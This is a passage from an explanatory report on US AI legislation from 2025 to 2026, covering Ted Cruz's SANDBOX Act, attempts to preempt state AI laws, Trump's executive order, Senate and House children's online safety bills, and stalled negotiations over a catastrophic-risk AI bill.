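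The first obstacle would be the FTC, which under the bill would weigh the toy's benefits against the risks of harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. The bill defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which would not cover a child's loss of privacy. That loss would also be hard to classify as a risk to health and safety. The FTC would have a stronger case under unfair or deceptive practices, because the 1998 law treats a breach of the children's rule as one. It could refuse the waiver on that ground or suggest safeguards, such as deleting each recording within a day.

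If the FTC refused, the company could promise to delete the recordings and appeal to the White House science office. The office's director could approve the waiver if he found that the promise "sufficiently addresses" the FTC's concerns. The government's part of the process would take about six and a half months, even if the FTC used its extension. The waiver could last ten years, and during that time the FTC could not fine the company for doing what it allowed. The 1998 law gives parents no right to sue, though some might have a claim under state law.

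Such a waiver would be hard to defend politically, and Cruz, a cosponsor of COPPA 2.0, has shown no sign of wanting one. But his bill does not exempt children's rules, so families would have to rely on the judgment of the FTC and the White House.

### Critics and supporters

J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the bill would give companies with untested products "hall passes" from public safety rules, according to Roll Call. The National Consumer Law Center signed a letter that opposed the bill and objected to waivers that could last a decade (NCLC, *Letter opposing S.2750 (Cruz), Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Normalization and Diffusion*).

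Cruz answered that a sandbox is "not a free pass." "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI," he said in the statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee. That is true of fraud and negligence, but it can't be true of a waived rule, because a waiver lets a company do what the rule forbids. Branch overstated his case too when he said the bill "lets companies skirt accountability," since consumers could still sue and companies would have to report harm. A more serious worry is that the final decision on waivers would rest with an office that can propose its own waivers to speed up AI development.

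The best argument for the bill is that many federal rules are older than the technology. Some transportation rules assume a human driver, for instance, and a company may struggle to show that a driverless vehicle is safe if it can't put one on the road. R Street's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* defends sandboxes as a way to try out new policy where existing rules hold back innovation. Kraus accepted that old rules can fit badly, but he argued that driverless cars probably need new standards rather than none, and that the bill does nothing to favor rewriting a rule over repealing it. He also noted that the Chamber of Commerce had asked the White House to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they denied someone credit, which is a request the sandbox might really receive, unlike the toy example.

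The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, including Meta, Microsoft, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Chamber of Commerce. None is a children's safety or privacy group.

Cruz introduced the bill without cosponsors. According to Congress Docket's *S. 2750 SANDBOX Act*, the Senate referred it to his own committee the same day, and it had not moved further as of June 2026. Cruz could have scheduled a markup at any time, so he either lacked the votes or had other priorities.

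### The defense bill and the executive order

In late 2025 Cruz returned to preemption. He and Scalise circulated language to override state AI laws and hoped to attach it to the defense bill, according to an Axios report cited in Adams (2025), *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA*. The defense bill is attractive because Congress passes one every year. The wording was not public, and Adams warned that it might void many state laws protecting children.

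More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress in opposition, according to *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group's president, Brad Carson, said voters wanted safeguards for children and not "a rules-free zone for Big Tech." Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that on December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said he was still looking for another.

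The Byrd rule had given Cruz a procedural reason to leave kids' safety and privacy laws out of the budget bill. It did not apply to the defense bill, so Congress could have passed preemption and a version of KOSA together. Cruz appears not to have said publicly whether he wanted that or how his language would have affected state child safety laws.

On December 11, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, with Cruz standing beside him. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them and the Commerce Department to list the worst of them, according to the Nashua Telegraph's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). In the order, he also called on Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would forbid conflicting state laws and ensure that "children are protected" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He told his advisers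 to draft a recommendation for that legislation, but not to propose overriding state child safety laws.

That instruction was a carve-out. Trump's line about ensuring that children are protected was more open, since Congress could satisfy it by sparing state laws or by passing a federal one. The exception applied only to the draft legislation, not to the task force's lawsuits. For those, states had a spoken assurance from David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who said at the signing, "Kid safety, we're going to protect," according to Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control*.

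Sacks named Cruz as one of the lawmakers who would help define the federal framework. Cruz spoke at the ceremony about historical precedent and the economic stakes, but he does not appear to have said whether he accepted the exception for children. He had agreed to a similar exception in his compromise with Blackburn, so he probably would not have objected.

Trump's advisers published their recommendations in March 2026. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) would let states keep their "generally applicable laws protecting children," such as bans on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated material. As with the moratorium, "generally applicable" would leave doubt about whether states could keep laws written specifically for AI chatbots.

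## The 2026 attempts to trade preemption for kids' safety laws

Blackburn wanted Congress to go beyond the carve-out for children in the White House's March recommendations and pass new federal protections for them in the same bill as AI preemption. By June the White House was negotiating with her over such a package, and in July Cruz said he expected to support it. But Blackburn appears never to have introduced it, and in August Cruz's committee approved KOSA and three other children's bills separately from AI preemption. By September Cruz was working on a different trade, in which AI companies would accept federal duties to prevent catastrophes.

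### Blackburn's package

On March 18, Blackburn released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It would write Trump's December executive order into law and create "one rulebook" for AI, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She told The Daily Signal that she would accept changes but that her red lines included the Senate version of KOSA and the GUARD Act, a bill to protect minors from chatbots. The GUARD Act would let people sue chatbot companies, so it would have revived Cruz's old objection to private rights of action.

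By June she was negotiating with the White House over a package without the GUARD Act. Her spokesperson said it would include the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements, according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026). In exchange, Congress would override state AI laws, for three years according to Stan. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* that the package would also include the App Store Accountability Act, which requires parental consent before minors download apps.

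Negotiators still had to settle which state laws the federal bills would override. Blackburn promised no "blanket preemption," according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*. Her office called its approach "subject-matter" preemption, the James Madison Institute noted. This approach would override only state AI laws on the subjects the federal bills covered, according to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*.

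Such narrow preemption would mainly have overridden state laws that protect children and performers, and it would have given AI companies much less relief than the 2025 moratorium would have. It might have overridden a state law requiring age checks for chatbots, but presumably not Colorado's law against AI discrimination in employment, because none of the bills dealt with hiring. Depending on the wording, it might even have reached Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Blackburn had fought to save a year earlier, since the NO FAKES Act covers the same subject.

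Some White House staff wanted broader preemption. In June, Kratsios and other officials briefed child safety groups on five points, two of them about state AI laws. Mitchell's sources said these points would override all state social media protections for children and state versions of the GUARD Act, as well as state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act. A state could then have lost its chatbot law for minors even though the federal package, as described, did not include the GUARD Act. A White House official told Mitchell that the meeting was preliminary and the White House had no position on the proposals.

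### Objections to the trade

Child safety groups worried most that the package would override more than it would protect. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Mitchell that with broad preemption "you're going to preempt far more than what you protect." He wanted Congress to override state laws only on matters where it provided a federal protection. Blackburn's office described a similar approach, but Cochrane and others were waiting to see the text.

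They grew more suspicious when Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA in mid-June, after reports that the White House was packaging the bill with preemption, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*. An advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that if Meta no longer objected to the bill, it was probably a version the advocate wouldn't want. But Meta had another reason to change its mind, because the App Store Accountability Act could shift some responsibility for children's safety from Meta to Apple and Google.

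Some supporters of preemption disliked the trade too. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that thought Congress had been wrong to remove the moratorium, warned in *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026) that the pairing "could sabotage the ongoing debate surrounding each of these issues." The James Madison Institute called preemption on these terms a "Pyrrhic victory," arguing that Americans would give up their freedom to speak online in exchange.

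In an analysis linked from the post *Senate Commerce will markup Blackburn's package of AI and kids safety bills*, the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that the package would not justify preempting state AI laws. The center had supported APRA, which would also have overridden state laws, so it did not oppose every such trade. One reason to agree is that state AI laws protect many adults, such as job and loan applicants, whom KOSA would not help. This is a strong objection to broad preemption but a weaker one to Blackburn's version, which would have left those laws in place if her office described it accurately.

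The Daily Signal's *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026) accepted that if Congress took over the whole field from the states, it would have to pass KOSA's duty of care, the GUARD Act's right to sue, app store rules and age checks for pornography sites, and that "anything less would be difficult to justify." The alternative was to override only state laws that conflict with federal ones. This would leave more state laws in place, although companies could still go to court over what counts as a conflict.

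### The House's weaker bill

A deal in the Senate would also have to pass the House, where the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act in March. The bill's version of KOSA omitted the duty of care. The 20 Texas state senators who wrote to Cruz and Cornyn that month called this version "considerably weaker," according to Mitchell. They also objected to a clause that would invalidate conflicting state laws. They asked the two senators to support legislation like the Senate's KOSA, which they said would let states protect children more strongly.

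In June the committee's leaders, Republican Brett Guthrie of Kentucky and Democrat Frank Pallone of New Jersey, agreed on a revision that addressed about half of the Texans' complaint. The revised bill set a minimum standard, so states could pass stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). It still had no duty of care. Instead, it would require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms, which included sexual exploitation, drugs and gambling but not eating disorders or depression.

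Cantwell said social media companies could use the House bill to get lawsuits against them dismissed. NetChoice preferred it to the Senate's bill but thought it had the same constitutional problems. The House passed the bill at the end of June. Blackburn and Blumenthal had declared a KOSA without the duty of care "dead on arrival," according to CyberScoop's *Senate set to debate package of bills*. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that the House and Senate were far apart on key provisions and that White House factions disagreed over how broadly any deal should override state AI laws.

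Children's privacy was less divisive. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Senate passed COPPA 2.0 by unanimous consent earlier in 2026, so neither Cruz nor any other senator objected. The House put its own version of the bill's protections into the KIDS Act, along with a data broker registry, but the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

No privacy law for adults was close to passing. A House Republican bill was stuck in committee, and neither party's senators treated comprehensive privacy as an immediate priority (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). Cruz had called for such a law in 2024, but it was not visibly part of the 2026 trade.

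### What Cruz said in July

Cruz had already promised parents at a May 12 rally outside the Capitol that his committee would advance KOSA and other kids' bills, though he didn't say whether it would advance them together. "If we do nothing else in Washington, we need to be protecting our kids," he said, according to The Washington Times. In June he told Politico that the coming markup was for "legislation that has a real chance of passing into law," Duball reported.

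Blackburn's package did not clearly meet that standard. On July 20, Trump met Cruz and Blackburn in the Oval Office and did not give her package a final endorsement. Cruz doubted it had the votes in the Senate. Duball thought the House's competing work on AI and children's safety partly explained Cruz's and Trump's apparent reluctance.

On July 21, Cruz said that if Blackburn introduced her bill with narrow preemption, "it's my intention to mark it up" and "I would expect to support it," according to NAMIC. His earlier statement was a forecast about other senators, so the two are compatible. Still, NAMIC had reason to call the new statement a pivot. In 2025 Cruz had offered carve-outs for state child safety laws, and his September framework had called for preemption without tying it to a new federal protection. Now he said he expected to support a bill that combined preemption with KOSA.

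His promise depended on Blackburn first introducing a bill with narrow preemption. She had not introduced one when he spoke, and she appears not to have done so since, so Cruz never had to schedule a vote on the package or decide whether its wording was acceptable. It is also unclear how much he wanted preemption on her terms, since it would have left in force most of the state AI laws he had complained about.

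### The August 5 markup

Cruz planned a markup of AI bills before the Senate's August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The committee instead met on August 5 to consider five children's bills. It approved four by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

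KOSA was the most important. Its duty of care would cover social media, video game, messaging and streaming companies, which would also have to turn on protective settings for minors by default. Bereaved parents had written to Cruz and Cantwell asking them not to change the bill's duty of care or its protections for state laws, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The parents and the Texas senators evidently understood KOSA as a federal minimum that states could exceed. In 2024, however, Cruz had praised its preemption clause, saying it would limit lawsuits under differing state laws. A court would decide whose reading was right. Even so, a dispute over kids' online safety laws is much smaller than one over every state AI law.

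The CHATBOT Act, which Cruz wrote with Schatz, would require AI companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents oversee their children's chatbot use. A 15-year-old would need a parent's consent to use a chatbot, and the company would have to start the account on its most protective settings. According to Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, Cantwell said at the meeting that parents could limit their children's time on it and turn off push notifications and rewards.

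If the teenager talked about suicide, the company would have to point the teenager to crisis resources and notify the parent through the linked family account. It would have to make reasonable efforts to keep the chatbot from producing obscene material or helping with a suicide. The version Cruz introduced in May would also have banned targeted advertising to children, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz, Curtis, Schiff Introduce New Bill Giving Parents Control*.

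The bill would give every state something like the suicide hotline rule that New York was considering when Cruz proposed his moratorium. It would let parents decide whether minors can use recreational companion chatbots, whereas Minnesota's proposal would ban them for minors. Supporters included Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned against preemption in the defense bill, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz's CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

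Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit how long chatbots could keep and use what a child told them. The committee adopted a modified amendment from Cruz, who argued in the debate that parents should be able to choose a longer period because a chatbot that remembers past conversations is more useful for tasks like learning a language. According to Liu, Cantwell answered that unlimited memory would put children at risk. Cruz's argument is reasonable for a language tutor, but the same setting could let a companion chatbot keep years of a child's private conversations. Cruz preferred to leave that choice to parents, as in his own bill.

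The fourth bill, from Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, would order a study of AI toys and a joint action plan from two federal agencies. It would impose no rules on toy companies, so there is little reason for it to override state law. But states have been regulating chatbots, so a preemption clause in either of the two chatbot bills could replace stricter state rules. The committee's announcements mention neither such a clause nor a general override of state AI laws in any of the four bills.

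The committee also voted 15–13, along party lines, for the SCREEN Act, which would require pornography sites to check users' ages. Too few members attended in person for the vote to count under Senate rules.

Civil rights groups led by the Leadership Conference's technology center said the bills lacked enforceable AI rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data for people of all ages. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute called KOSA "a dangerous assault on free speech." Cruz said the committee would next seek passage in the full Senate and keep negotiating with the House.

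### Preemption for catastrophic risks

In September, Cruz was negotiating with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Klobuchar, his partner on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, over a bill to regulate the most advanced AI models. The draft would create a duty of care requiring AI developers to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks," Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also bar states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as someone using AI to design a biological weapon.

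This was another pairing, but it had little to do with children. It would probably have left state laws on chatbots for minors alone, but it might have weakened laws like the AI safety act that Illinois adopted in July. The subject was a notable change for Cruz, who two years earlier had complained of AI regulation based on "doomsday prophecies." He publicly committed to less than Senate aides described, saying on X only that he was working on legislation to "address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats."

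According to Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, this looked like the only AI safety bill in Congress with a chance before 2027. But Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, thought an AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections and probably afterward too. He was seeking unanimous consent for a narrower bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for their AI.

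The negotiators disagreed over who would run the safety tests. Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. By September 29 the talks had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said, adding that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress in January. He said this frustrated him, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

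Punchbowl's sources blamed disagreements with the AI company Anthropic for putting the bill on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill*. Anthropic had backed AI safety bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, so one disagreement may have been over preempting such laws.

Cruz also objected on the Senate floor to a separate bill to create an AI Safety Board, preventing the bill from passing by unanimous consent. He was willing to discuss federal control over AI models in a bill he was helping to write, and his objection kept the other bill from advancing first.

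The three senators appear not to have released a bill by early December. Democrats won control of the Senate in the November elections, so in January Cruz will lose the chairmanship and his control over which bills the committee takes up. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, will most likely replace him. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected state AI laws to keep differing but thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Republicans will still have enough votes to filibuster a bill.
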